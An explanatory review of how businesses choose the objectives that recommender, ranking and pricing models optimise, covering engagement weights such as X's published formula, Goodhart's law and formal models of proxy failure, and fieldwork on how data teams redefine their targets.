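# Who sets the objective of deployed business machine learning, and how it goes wrong

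## From a business goal to the number a model maximises

Businesses use machine learning to make very large numbers of small decisions, such as which video to play next, in what order to list hotels, and what to charge for a seat. A machine-learning model is a program fitted to past data to predict something about new cases, such as the chance that a particular person will click on a post. Recommender systems use such predictions to pick items for each user. Ranking systems order items, as on a search page or social feed, and pricing systems set prices. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, trace modern recommenders to research prototypes of the early 1990s and date the first successful commercial uses to the same decade.

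Every such system has an objective, the quantity that its builders set it up to maximise or minimise. In the textbook version, a recommender shows user u the item i with the highest f(u, i), where f gives every pairing of user and item a number. The mathematics doesn't determine what f should measure. Researchers long used the user's predicted star rating, but Castells and Jannach note that f can just as well include the provider's profit. Somebody at the firm has to choose, and usually has to settle for a proxy, something measurable that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. Server logs record what people clicked, for example, but not whether an evening's viewing was worth the time.

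### The layers of an objective

Suppose the managers of a social app want people to find it worth their time. To track that goal, they pick a key performance indicator (KPI), a number the firm uses to judge a team or product. Common KPIs for recommenders include the click-through rate (the share of displayed items that people click), sales, and engagement, which means recorded user activity such as clicks, comments, watch time and return visits.

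A KPI such as daily users moves slowly and for many reasons, including school holidays. To judge a single change, teams therefore run an A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the results. They agree in advance on a decision metric, the measure they will use to judge the test, which Microsoft's experimenters call the overall evaluation criterion. Many teams add guardrail metrics, which a change may not worsen beyond a set limit. The app's team might launch a new feed if it raises visits per person and complaints rise by no more than 1 per cent.

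The ranking score is closer to the model. It is a formula that combines several predictions into one number, which the app uses to order posts. Each prediction has a weight that sets how much the predicted action counts. The target variable, or label, is at the lowest level, and is the outcome that engineers train a model to predict. Some systems learn instead from a reward signal, which is feedback that training pushes them to get more of.

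| Layer | In the imagined app | Who usually handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal in words | People find the app worth their time | Executives |
| KPI | Number of people who open the app each day | Executives and product managers |
| Decision metric | Change in visits per person during a two-week test | Product managers and data scientists |
| Ranking score | 1 × chance of a click + 5 × chance of a comment | Data scientists and engineers, often with a product manager |
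| Target variable or reward signal | Whether this person clicked on this post | Engineers |

A product manager answers for what a product does and how well it performs, a data scientist designs the tests and analyses the results, and an engineer builds and runs the models. The right-hand column is a rule of thumb, and fieldwork inside firms complicates it. Castells and Jannach say only that the "responsible organizational units" choose the KPI. Smaller firms often buy the lower layers from an outside vendor. One such vendor, Recombee, describes in *Modern Recommender Systems* how it derives a client's objectives from user needs, business requirements and strategy, but this leaves open who decides when these conflict. The objective owner is the person or body with the final say, including the authority to set, change or suspend an objective, and need not be the engineer who types the weight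 into a file.

The layers matter because people talk past each other about them. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, wrote up a day-long workshop whose 18 participants included staff of seven large platforms. They point out that "platforms maximise X" has four possible meanings. X may be a topline goal for a team or the whole company, such as daily users or revenue. It may be a team's target over six to twelve months, which the firm measures against a "holdback" group of users who never received the new features. It may be the metric that decides a launch after a test of a week or two, or it may be a term in the ranking formula. (They also use "engagement" more narrowly than here, for actions on single items, and call the choice to come back "retention".)

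A firm can do well at one of these levels and badly at another. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook gave a random group of users a feed ranked with fewer terms for post quality. After one month these users were more active on most measures, viewing about 0.4 per cent more posts, so a team that stopped the test then would have chosen this feed. After two years they were less active overall.

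### The four-layer framework for recommenders

In *Recommendations with a Purpose*, Jannach and Adomavicius (2016) reviewed 63 long papers from two years of the main conference on recommender systems. About 85 per cent used some measure of predictive accuracy, while about 20 per cent looked at business measures such as click-through. Hardly any researchers asked what the recommendations were for. Jannach and Adomavicius propose a framework similar to the one above, with four layers: the overarching goal, the purpose of the recommender, the system task, and the computational metric.

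In their example, a music service's goal is more revenue through long-term loyalty. The recommender's purpose could be to maximise monthly renewals by keeping subscribers active. One task that serves this purpose is to find artists the listener probably does not know but would like. The metrics could combine accuracy, novelty and surprise with the number of subscriptions in an A/B test.

The framework does more than classify, because its upper two layers each come in two versions, one for the consumer and one for the provider, while the lower two do not. On a film site, the task "find good items" may serve both a viewer's wish for a satisfying evening and the company's wish for more activity. Viewers who watch more films are not necessarily more satisfied, and better accuracy guarantees neither more viewing nor more satisfaction. Engineers who work only on the lower layers can therefore improve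 their metrics for years without learning whose purpose they have served. The framework is less helpful for choosing weights, the step where many disputes over social feeds arise, because it has no separate layer for them.

### One weight, two feeds

Suppose the imagined app has two posts to place at the top of one user's feed. For each post, the app's models predict the chance that the user will click, comment, or press "hide".

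| | Click | Comment | Hide | Score, hide weight 0 | Score, hide weight −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Post B | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

With a weight of 1 on clicks, 5 on comments and 0 on hiding, post A scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 and post B scores 0.06 + 0.15 = 0.21, so B ranks first. If somebody then changes the weight on hiding to −10, post A loses 0.01 and post B loses 0.10, so A ranks first by 0.14 to 0.11. The models and their predictions are the same as before, and the predictions are just as accurate. The order changes once the penalty for hiding passes about 6.7. Even without a penalty, A would have ranked first if the weight on comments had been less than 2.

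Platforms cannot determine the right weights from data alone. Cunningham and colleagues report that the core of a platform's ranking is typically a weighted sum like this one, often with hundreds of further terms and adjustments, and that platforms want to know which weights keep users coming back in the long run. Finding out by experiment would take many large, long trials, so firms test only a small share of the possible combinations. Analysing past behaviour gives more precise estimates, but they have biases that are hard to remove. The workshop found no consensus on best practice, so platforms still rely a good deal on judgement.

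The social network X, formerly Twitter, released code in 2023 that included its engagement formula. It was the first major social platform to publish one, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, and the core of the formula was the same sum of probabilities times weights. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, gives the positive weights from an August 2026 release: about 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, a quote or a share by private message, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like.

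*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outside developer's walkthrough of the same code, explains that each weight multiplies the predicted chance that this particular viewer will act, not the number of people who have already done so. The weights therefore don't mean that one reply is worth ten likes. Rare actions need large weights because their tiny probabilities would otherwise add almost nothing to the total. That is a reason for the weight of −234 on reporting a post, though it doesn't explain why the figure is 234 and not 150.

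The walk-through also describes the weights as constants in a configuration file, separate from the model that makes some sixty predictions per post. In one documented change, X raised the weight on replies from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other. The weights change often. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an outside reader's log of the releases, records the weight on "not interested" moving from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December. In a plain weighted sum, only the ratios between weights affect the order, so the larger number does not by itself mean a harsher penalty. A like counted 0.708 by December, which made the penalty equal to about 79 likes. In August it was about 86, if that month's figures for likes and "not interested" come from the same release.

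Because predicting and weighing are separate steps, researchers have been able to study the weighing alone. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) simulates X's ranker and changes only the scoring rule. A post with twice the median score gets twice the median post's exposure, up to a ceiling of 50,000 showings, so changing the weights directly changes how many people see each post. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) produces two different feeds from the same tweets. One feed uses positive weights on achievement and dominance and a negative weight on humility, while the other puts humility at the top.

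### What the model itself learns

Engineers train each model in the two-post example to minimise its prediction errors, not to maximise anything the business cares about. The ranking step then sorts posts by the combined score, so the choice of target variable still affects both the score and the ranking. Most firms now train on behaviour because few users leave ratings. In such data, an entry is typically either 1, meaning that the person viewed or bought the item, or missing. Castells and Jannach caution that a purchase does not prove that the buyer liked the item. The data also usually contain no negative examples, because a missing entry may mean either that the person disliked the item or that they never came across it.

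A reward signal works more directly. In the simplest version, called a multi-armed bandit after the slot machine, the system shows an item, receives a reward such as 1 for a click and 0 for none, and adjusts its later choices to collect as much reward as possible over time. It sometimes shows items of uncertain appeal to learn about them. The training process itself is designed to maximise the reward, so nobody weighs a click against a hide in a separate step. Designers who want that trade-off have to build it into the reward.

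### Three ways to go wrong

Misspecification is a gap between the written objective and the goal it was meant to serve. It takes two forms, which need different fixes. A third kind of failure involves no misspecification.

Sometimes the proxy measures the goal badly from the start. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a "like" on a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys, which may be for the event, the artist or the dress. Castells and Jannach imagine a viewer who enjoyed two Avengers films and is recommended three more. The system may be 100 per cent accurate and still be of little use, because the viewer would have rented those films anyway. The remedy is a better proxy, such as the mix of clicks and watching time that YouTube began maximising in 2012 in place of clicks alone. YouTube reported fewer clicks at first and better retention later.

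In other cases the proxy was sound until people began to optimise it. This is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once somebody makes it a target. Theorists have since given it formal versions. High engagement, for example, may be a fair sign of a good post until a feed rewards it and publishers start to chase it. In 2019 Facebook found that people mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia were running a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. Their main tactic was to repost copied material that had already drawn high engagement. X has had the same problem with replies. According to Mick, X now labels posts that fish for replies and says that predicted replies no longer count towards the rank of a labelled post, though the public code does not confirm that this change is switched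 on. More careful measurement at the outset would not have prevented these problems. A firm has to keep checking whether the proxy still tracks the goal, and limit how strongly it optimises the proxy.

The remaining failure is an objective that serves the firm as intended but harms somebody else. Jannach and Adomavicius describe a shop that steers customers towards high-margin goods that still match their tastes reasonably well. Customers who assume the suggestions are the most relevant or most popular items keep making slightly worse purchases than they could have. A hotel site that earns commission on each booking has the same incentive. Better measurement does not help, because the firm measured what it wanted and got it. Change has to come from a different owner of the objective, or from customers, competitors or the law.

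The boundaries are not always sharp. If the shop's customers eventually notice and leave, the margin objective was also a bad proxy for the firm's own long-run profit. A workable test is whether the objective owner would keep the objective if they knew all its effects.

An outsider also cannot tell from the formula alone which failure occurred. The weight on hiding may be 0 because the team never thought about hides. Comments may have been a good sign of enjoyment until some authors learned to provoke them. Or the team may have known that post B annoyed people and left the weight at 0 because arguments sell advertising. The code would be identical in each case, so telling them apart would require evidence about what people at the firm knew and intended.

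### Prices

A shop's objective differs from a feed's even when no software sets prices. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (Zou and Sun, 2025) reviews 228 industrial papers and divides the systems into those that aim at transactions and those that aim at content consumption. Price hardly matters to a music or news subscriber once the subscription is running. In a shop, price can make clicks, the number of sales and the total value of sales diverge. An item may attract clicks but not sell because it costs too much, while cheap items sell readily but leave the total value of sales low.

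A pricing system predicts how many people will buy at each price, then sets the price, typically to maximise revenue or profit. Suppose an item costs a seller £6, and the model predicts 100 sales at £10 and 70 at £12. Revenue would be £1,000 at the lower price and £840 at the higher one, so a system that maximises revenue charges £10. Profit would be £400 at the lower price and £420 at the higher one, so a system that maximises profit charges £12. Charging £12 instead of £10 earns the firm £20 more profit, while the 70 remaining buyers pay £140 more in total and 30 people go without the item.

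A feed's designers have to invent weights for how much a comment counts relative to a user hiding a post. A pricing team can already compare outcomes in money, and its objective is much closer to what the firm wants. That objective can still mismeasure, for instance by counting this month's margin and missing the customers who do not return next year. But the interests of buyer and seller conflict directly in the formula, so when a pricing system leaves buyers worse off, mismeasurement is a less likely explanation than when a feed leaves its users worse off.

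## Why maximising a proxy can damage the goal: the theory

Most proxies are roughly right. People click more on things that interest them, so a feed ranked by predicted clicks will usually beat a random one. But economists and computer scientists have built several small mathematical models in which optimising such a proxy further makes the outcome worse, with a different assumption causing the harm in each.

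### Selecting on a noisy score

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. The simplest, which they call regressional, needs only measurement error. Suppose every post has a true value to the reader, and its score is that value plus a random error. Value and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve centred on zero with a variance of 1. A feed then picks out a post that scores 3. Its expected value is:

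score × variance of value ÷ (variance of value + variance of error) = 3 × 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 1.5

On average, half of the high score is luck. With an error variance of 4, the expected value would be 0.6. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable because any inexact measure will overstate the goal among the top scorers.

The effect is disappointing but harmless, because a post that scores 4 still has a higher expected value (2) than one that scores 3 (1.5). *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, describes this as seemingly the easiest variant to beat, since a designer can use Bayes' rule to shrink each score towards the average, as the formula above does. Shrinking changes the ranking only when some scores are noisier than others. A post that scores 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected value of 2, so it should rank above the post that scored 3.

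The assumption that the error is independent of value matters a good deal. Dull posts may need louder headlines, for example, which would make the error largest where the value is lowest. If the error has a variance of 4 and a correlation of −0.75 with value, a post that scores 3 has an expected value of −0.75, and posts with higher scores are worse on average. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal version of the law that doesn't assume independence.

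The bell curve also matters, because the outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They call the law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. For example, suppose 99 per cent of posts have scores that exactly match their value, and bots add 10 points to the other 1 per cent, chosen at random. Posts that score 3 are then worth about 3, but bots have boosted almost all the posts that score 10, and those posts are worth 0 on average. A feed that shows every post scoring above 5 therefore does no better, on average, than one that picks posts at random.

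Manheim and Garrabrant's other mechanisms don't depend on luck:

- **Extremal:** optimisation pushes the system into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Ten more minutes of viewing may be a good sign at half an hour a day and a bad one at five hours. *Embedded Agency* treats this variant as harder to anticipate, because the change can come with little warning.
- **Causal:** the intervention itself breaks the link between measure and goal, as when a teacher raises pupils' grades without teaching them anything.
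- **Adversarial:** other people with their own aims respond to the measure. The standard story, possibly a legend, is of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras and found that people had begun to breed them. The page owners who reposted proven material on Facebook were doing much the same.

A ranking can produce the causal kind without anyone cheating. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes the MusicLab experiment, which ranked songs by unknown artists by their number of earlier downloads. Songs with more early downloads gained still more because they appeared higher on the list. A song's popularity varied widely between identical set-ups, and its quality predicted its popularity poorly.

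### Goods that the objective leaves out

A perfectly accurate measure can still do damage if it is incomplete. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a case in which people care about several attributes of the world, but the objective includes only some of them. A shared constraint, such as limited attention or screen space, forces trade-offs between the attributes. Omitted attributes don't count towards the objective, so the optimiser keeps moving resources away from them. If the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum.

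Suppose a firm divides a budget of 10 between a measured good a and an unmeasured good b, and the true value is √a + √b. The firm starts at a = 2 and maximises a.

| a (measured) | b (unmeasured) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The first three units the firm moves help, the next three cancel that gain, and the last two leave the firm worse off than when it started. A team that checked the results at a = 5 would correctly conclude that maximising a had so far left the firm better off.

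The result depends on the square roots, which represent diminishing returns. If the true value were a + b, it would stay at 10 throughout. If it were 2a + b, it would rise from 12 to 20, and maximising a would be the right policy. The result also depends on the shared budget, because if engineers could raise a without taking anything from b, true value could only rise. The size of the loss depends on how far b can fall. Here b cannot fall below 0, so the loss is limited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem, in which true value can end up below any given level, requires at least one omitted attribute that can fall far enough.

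Their example is a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. It starts with a chronological or random feed that is high in diversity and well-being. Whichever two attributes the designers reward, optimisation eventually leaves total value below its starting level. Adding a second metric therefore does not remove the problem while the objective still omits other things the designers care about.

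The model also suggests two remedies. One is to hold the omitted goods fixed, which is roughly what a guardrail metric does. In the budget example, a rule that b may not fall below 5 would stop the firm at the best point. The other is to keep revising the objective. At a = 2, raising a adds value at a rate of about 0.35 per unit, while the matching fall in b removes about 0.18, so it makes sense to reward a. At a = 5 the rates are equal, and the objective owner should stop rewarding a. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such repeated revision brings steady gains, provided the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the interval between checks. Both remedies require someone to track b, and the firm may have left b out because it was hard to measure.

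### Paying people for the measurable part of a job

Employees also respond to objectives. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) ask why so many firms pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers who respond strongly to bonuses. They argue that most jobs consist of several tasks that compete for the worker's attention, so a bonus for the measurable task draws effort away from the others. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time on anything the test leaves out.

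Suppose a data scientist is willing to work 10 hours a week on the two goods in the budget example and doesn't mind how the hours are split. On a fixed salary, the data scientist will follow a manager's request to spend five hours on each, which yields a value of 4.47. Any bonus for a, however small, makes it worthwhile to spend all 10 hours on a, and the value drops to 3.16. The bonus would have to be large enough to get the data scientist to work 20 hours on a to bring the value back to 4.47.

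This works only if the tasks compete. If improving the quality of a feed also made it easier to raise clicks, a bonus for clicks would improve quality too. The case for a fixed salary also assumes that people do some useful work without a bonus. Software has no equivalent, since an engineer who removes the training target gets no useful model. Holmstrom and Milgrom also discuss job design, where a firm gives the measurable tasks to one employee and the hard-to-measure ones to another, so that a bonus for the measurable tasks does not draw effort away from the rest.

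### Impulses and considered wishes

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models how a platform can fail its users even when it aims only to make them happy, because it treats what they do as evidence of what they want. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

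In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side, which the paper calls system 1 and system 2. After each item, the impulsive side carries on automatically with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the content. Otherwise the considered side decides whether to stay. The considered side gets an average value v from each item for as long as its interest lasts, and its interest survives each item with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. A visit then has these averages:

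items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the visit the user wanted. The second covers the overrun, when the user has had enough but keeps scrolling. Suppose v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and the platform can change only p.

| Moreishness p | Items viewed | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
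| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.909 (10/11) | 15 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

As the platform raises p, visits triple in length and then stop altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only p varies, the content that maximises engagement always gives the user zero net benefit. They link the sudden stop to people who use an app heavily and then delete their accounts.

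Setting p to 0 removes the overrun, and longer visits are then usually a sign of happier users. Visit length and user benefit can still diverge if the platform finds content that holds people's interest for longer but gives them less per item, such as a long series of instructional videos where one short film would have done. Some moreishness can also benefit the user. If more moreish items are also somewhat more enjoyable, so that v = 3 + p, the user's net benefit peaks at 11.5, when p is about 0.55. How well maximising engagement serves users therefore depends on the catalogue. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that it comes close to the best outcome when no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value.

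Lerman gives a reason to expect drift in the harmful direction. A system trained to predict behaviour will tend to favour impulsive reactions over considered ones, because impulsive reactions are faster, more frequent and more alike from person to person, and so easier to predict. The argument is plausible, but it is conceptual, and Lerman doesn't show how strong the drift is.

Users can resist a system's recommendations by ignoring what they don't want to see more of. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out the burden this places on them. In one example, someone at work wants calm music, but songs by a favourite singer hold their attention longer and distract them. The system recommends whatever it predicts will hold users' attention longest, and learns about each user from what they accept or refuse. Turning down the singer's songs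 means giving up some pleasure now for better recommendations later.

When too few users share this person's wishes to make the system favour them, refusing the tempting item is worthwhile only for someone who looks far enough ahead. If calm music is worth 10 to the user and the singer is worth 8, the user has to look more than 10 ÷ (10 − 8) = 5 recommendations ahead. If the singer is worth 9, the user has to look more than 10 ahead. People who look less far ahead accept the tempting item every time, and in effect they adapt to the system instead of the system adapting to them.

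A "not interested" button reduces the patience users need, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. If pressing it lowers the user's utility by 1, and the singer's songs hold attention twice as long as calm ones, the horizon shrinks from 5 to 3.5. Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the system already knows how each type of user behaves. Neither assumption fully holds in a real app, and the model also leaves out the people who make the content. When enough users want the same thing, they can steer the system without such patience.

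### Weights when signals are noisy and producers respond

*Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) also models the producers. Two producers compete for the top place in one user's feed, and one has the better item. The platform ranks their items by a weighted sum of predicted actions, as in the two-post example. The paper describes each action by three properties: how much more likely the user is to take it on the better item than on the worse one (called "value-faithfulness"), how noisy the platform's prediction of it is, and how hard it is for producers to manipulate.

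The best weight on each action for the user is proportional to its value-faithfulness (how much more likely the action is on a better item) divided by the variance of its prediction. Suppose the probability of a like is 0.4 higher on the better item and its prediction has a variance of 0.04, while the probability of a click is only 0.1 higher but its prediction has a variance of 0.005. The ratios are 10 for the like and 20 for the click, so the click should get twice the weight, even though the like is four times as value-faithful. An action that reveals a lot about what users value can therefore need a small weight if the platform has too little data to predict it well.

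Surprisingly, manipulation makes no difference to the user. Both producers put the same effort into, say, clickbait headlines, so their efforts cancel out and the better item comes first exactly as often as it would without manipulation. Only the producers lose, because each has to spend effort to keep up with the other, so they would prefer more weight on actions that are hard to manipulate.

This conclusion is fragile because it depends on two assumptions. Milli and colleagues assume that effort changes how users respond to an item without changing the item itself, and they note that the result fails if effort also makes the item better. They also assume that both producers find it equally hard to provoke responses. If a publisher of invented stories can provoke comments more easily than a careful newspaper can, there is no reason for their efforts to cancel out.

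Milli and colleagues also tried their formula on data from about 70 million links shared on Facebook. They re-ranked the most-viewed links of 2017 month by month, using six reactions such as "like", "love" and "angry". They compared their weights with weights that ignored noise and with those Facebook reportedly used, which counted every emoji reaction five times as much as a like. Their formula's rankings scored higher on user value than either alternative, with less misinformation and better-quality websites. But they had to define value themselves, by how closely each reaction was associated with "love". Nobody saw the re-ranked links, so readers and publishers could not respond to them.

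### Long-run profit as a corrective

A natural objection to all these models is that market pressure corrects bad proxies. Users who get little from a service will leave, profits will fall, and either managers will change the objective or a rival will take the customers.

Kleinberg and colleagues' model is a favourable test of this reply, because the considered side of each user decides whether to visit and knows what a visit will be worth. Suppose two identical apps compete for the same user. An app that maximises engagement sets p at 10/11 and offers a net benefit of 0. A rival that lowers p to 0.9 offers 1 and wins the user. The apps then have to keep undercutting each other until p = 0, where the user gets the full 10 and competition has completely corrected the proxy.

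That result requires users to know before a visit how moreish each app is. They must also be able to switch apps, which is hard for someone whose friends are all on one network. And the firms must notice why people leave, which depends on what the firms measure.

Suppose an app has 100 users, again with v = 3 and q = 0.8. Half have modest alternatives (W = 1) and half have better ones (W = 2). At p = 0.714 (5/7), all 100 find a visit at least barely worthwhile, and each views 7.5 items, for a total of 750. At p = 0.909, the 50 users with better alternatives leave and the other 50 view 15 items each, for the same total. The change doubles the metric of a team that tracks average visit length but halves that of a team that counts users. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the number of users as well as the length of visits.

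Seeking profit need not lead the firm to the best setting for users either. If the app earns money from an advert beside each item, both settings bring in the same revenue. If it charges a flat subscription, the lower setting brings in twice as much, so the correction partly works. Reducing p to 0 would keep the same 100 subscribers and raise the net benefit from 7.5 to 10 for users with modest alternatives and from 0 to 5 for the others. But the firm has no financial reason to do this unless it can charge more for the better service. The threat of losing users ensures only that a visit is no worse for them than their next-best option.

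The correction can also be slow, so managers whose targets run for six or twelve months may never see a loss like the one in Facebook's two-year test of a feed with fewer quality terms. Some losses never appear in the firm's accounts. If the unmeasured good b is the well-being of people who don't use the service, b can fall to zero without the firm losing any customers. Long-run profit therefore corrects proxies that hurt the firm better than it corrects objectives that hurt other people.

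### The size of the effect

Theory alone cannot show whether optimising a proxy will do a real product almost no harm or a great deal. In the budget example, the loss depends on where the firm starts, how hard it optimises and how quickly returns diminish, and the square roots were only a convenient choice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an incomplete objective eventually does harm under their conditions, but that could happen next month or not within the product's life. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted their paper in 2020, but its meta-review recorded a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings.

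Kleinberg and colleagues' formulas show the difficulty most clearly, because a platform observes how many items people view but not p, q, v or W. For example, users of three apps might all view nine items per visit on average, with W = 1 in each case.

| | Moreishness p | Lasting interest q | Value per item v | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App 1 | 0 | 0.889 (8/9) | 3 | 9 | 18 |
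| App 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| App 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 | 9 | 1 |

A product manager who knows only that visits average nine items cannot tell which of the three apps the company is running. Satisfaction surveys, or experiments that switch off autoplay, could help to distinguish them.

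## Who chooses the target inside firms: fieldwork, interviews and surveys

In the models so far, the objective is given. A few researchers have watched people in firms choose one, or asked them afterwards how they did. The most detailed account follows a project that never went live, at a company that sold car dealers the names of possible customers.

### From "better leads" to a credit score of 500

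Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, report six months of fieldwork with the data science team of a large American e-commerce and media company. One of the two researchers worked on the team as a data scientist but did not lead this project. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit or a short credit history. Dealers paid for these details, known as leads.

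CarCorp's project manager asked the data scientists to "improve the quality" of the leads. Over the following months the two sides redefined that goal four times.

| Version of the goal | Who put it forward | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Better leads | Project manager | Dealers who get poor leads stop paying |
| Leads that a dealer can finance | Business team | Colleagues disagreed about "quality", but all accepted that a good lead brings the dealer business |
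| Leads matched to the dealer most likely to finance them | Business and data science teams | Each dealer had its own approval process |
| Leads with a high credit score | Business team | Few dealers shared their decisions, and scores weigh heavily in approval |
| Leads with a credit score above 500 | Business analysts | Market research and trade wisdom put the threshold there, and two classes were easier to handle than many |

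The matching version failed for lack of data. CarCorp processed nearly two million leads in 2017, but dealers had little incentive to report which ones they approved. The data scientists told the business team to invest in collecting those decisions. Meanwhile, both teams looked for something they could predict from existing records. American law barred CarCorp from getting exact credit scores without each person's consent. The company had only approximate ranges, from affiliates and lending agencies, for about 10 per cent of its leads. The business team asked whether machine learning could predict the range for the other 90 per cent.

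Suppliers drew their ranges differently: one might use 476–525 and another 451–500. A data scientist was still reconciling them when the analysts suggested the cut-off at 500, which removed most of that work. But many leads fell in the 476–525 range, on both sides of the cut-off, and the models separated them little better than chance. Free tax statistics by postcode did not help. The credit bureau Experian sold richer data, but the data scientist could not tell without buying it whether it would help, and the team decided not to buy it. Two months later the firm halted the project.

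The last change also affected borrowers. Under the matching version, someone with a score of 480 might still have reached a dealer who had lent to similar people before, but with the cut-off CarCorp would not have sent that person to any dealer. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching was fairer, because it would have repeated whatever biases dealers already had, while the cut-off might have introduced dealers to borrowers they usually overlooked. The team did not explicitly debate which was fairer. It chose between versions based on data, cost and technical difficulty.

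A series of sensible substitutions can end far from the original goal. Suppose each version of the goal has a correlation of 0.8 with the one before it, and each step's errors are independent of the others. After four steps, the correlation between the first version and the last is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. Nobody in the chain has to make a bad choice, and each person sees only a correlation of 0.8. By the end, even CarCorp's business analyst blamed the failure on the difficulty of telling different kinds of bad credit apart, rather than on not finding out what dealers wanted.

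This is one project at one firm. Passi and Barocas picked it because the redefinitions were unusually visible, though they report similar dynamics in the team's other work. The system never ran, so the case cannot show what happens once a firm optimises such a target.

### Making do with the data at hand

In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) looked for the same habits in education and healthcare. ("Bricolage" means building something from whatever is available.) They interviewed 15 data scientists for an hour each, asking how they had chosen a target in a past project and then having them reason through a hypothetical one. The participants came from the researchers' professional networks, and six held purely academic posts, so the study describes practices but can't show how common they are in business.

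The interviewees weighed five criteria when choosing a target: whether it measured the right thing (validity), how well a model could predict it, how simple it was, how much data and staff time it required, and whether it could be used at other sites. When a target fell short, they replaced or modified it. One researcher modelling complications of diabetes switched from heart disease to kidney function because heart disease was hard to predict. Kidney function was closely related to measurements already among the model's inputs, so it was doubtful whether the model had found anything useful. The researcher accepted this because the aim was to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about a model for use in a clinic.

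Teams also commonly borrowed a target or a measure of success from earlier work. The head of a team that built an essay-marking tool adopted the field's standard measure of accuracy, and got a model that almost never awarded the top mark of six. Some pupils rewrote their essays 30 to 60 times to try to get it. The standard measure penalises errors by the square of their size, which favours cautious guesses. Suppose an essay has a 40 per cent chance of deserving a six, 30 per cent a five and 30 per cent a four. Guessing six has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.5, while guessing five has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.7, so the model does better by guessing five even though six is the most likely mark. The team eventually switched to a measure that left pupils some chance of a perfect score.

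Colleagues whose work would be measured also had, in effect, a say in choosing the target. An analyst at an education company combined several signals into one estimate of pupils' "engagement". Software engineers and product managers distrusted the estimate when it contradicted what they believed about their new features. The analyst thought the combined measure was more valid but went back to a single outcome that these colleagues regarded as "hard data".

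Guerdan and colleagues found that their interviewees usually compromised on validity before other criteria, a pattern they call "standard erosion". They suggest, plausibly, that this happens because predictive performance, unlike validity, comes as a single figure. One interviewee would not proceed with a model whose AUC was below 0.7, but nobody described a comparable cut-off for validity. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

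Even so, Guerdan and colleagues argue against making teams fix the target before they see the data, because improvisation also produced good work. A maths-tutoring company needed to know which pupils were weak readers but had test scores for only a few schools. Its data scientist used performance on an early lesson as a stand-in and checked it against the available scores. A veterinary data scientist went through 20 to 30 rounds of corrections with a vet to define one disease. Another team dropped a model for coeliac disease, even though it predicted test results well, after noticing that its training data covered only patients who already looked ill to a doctor, whereas the clinic would have used it on everybody.

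Recommendation teams also give more attention to goals they can measure. For *Practitioners Versus Users*, Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users and ten practitioners at one large Chinese platform for local services such as restaurant meals. The engineers first tested a new model on past data, using AUC. If it passed, they used click-through and purchase rates in live use to decide whether to release it. They also wanted recommendations to be varied and novel. They had a simple rule for variety, such as requiring at least three categories among the top ten items, but they had no convincing measure of novelty and left improving it directly for the future.

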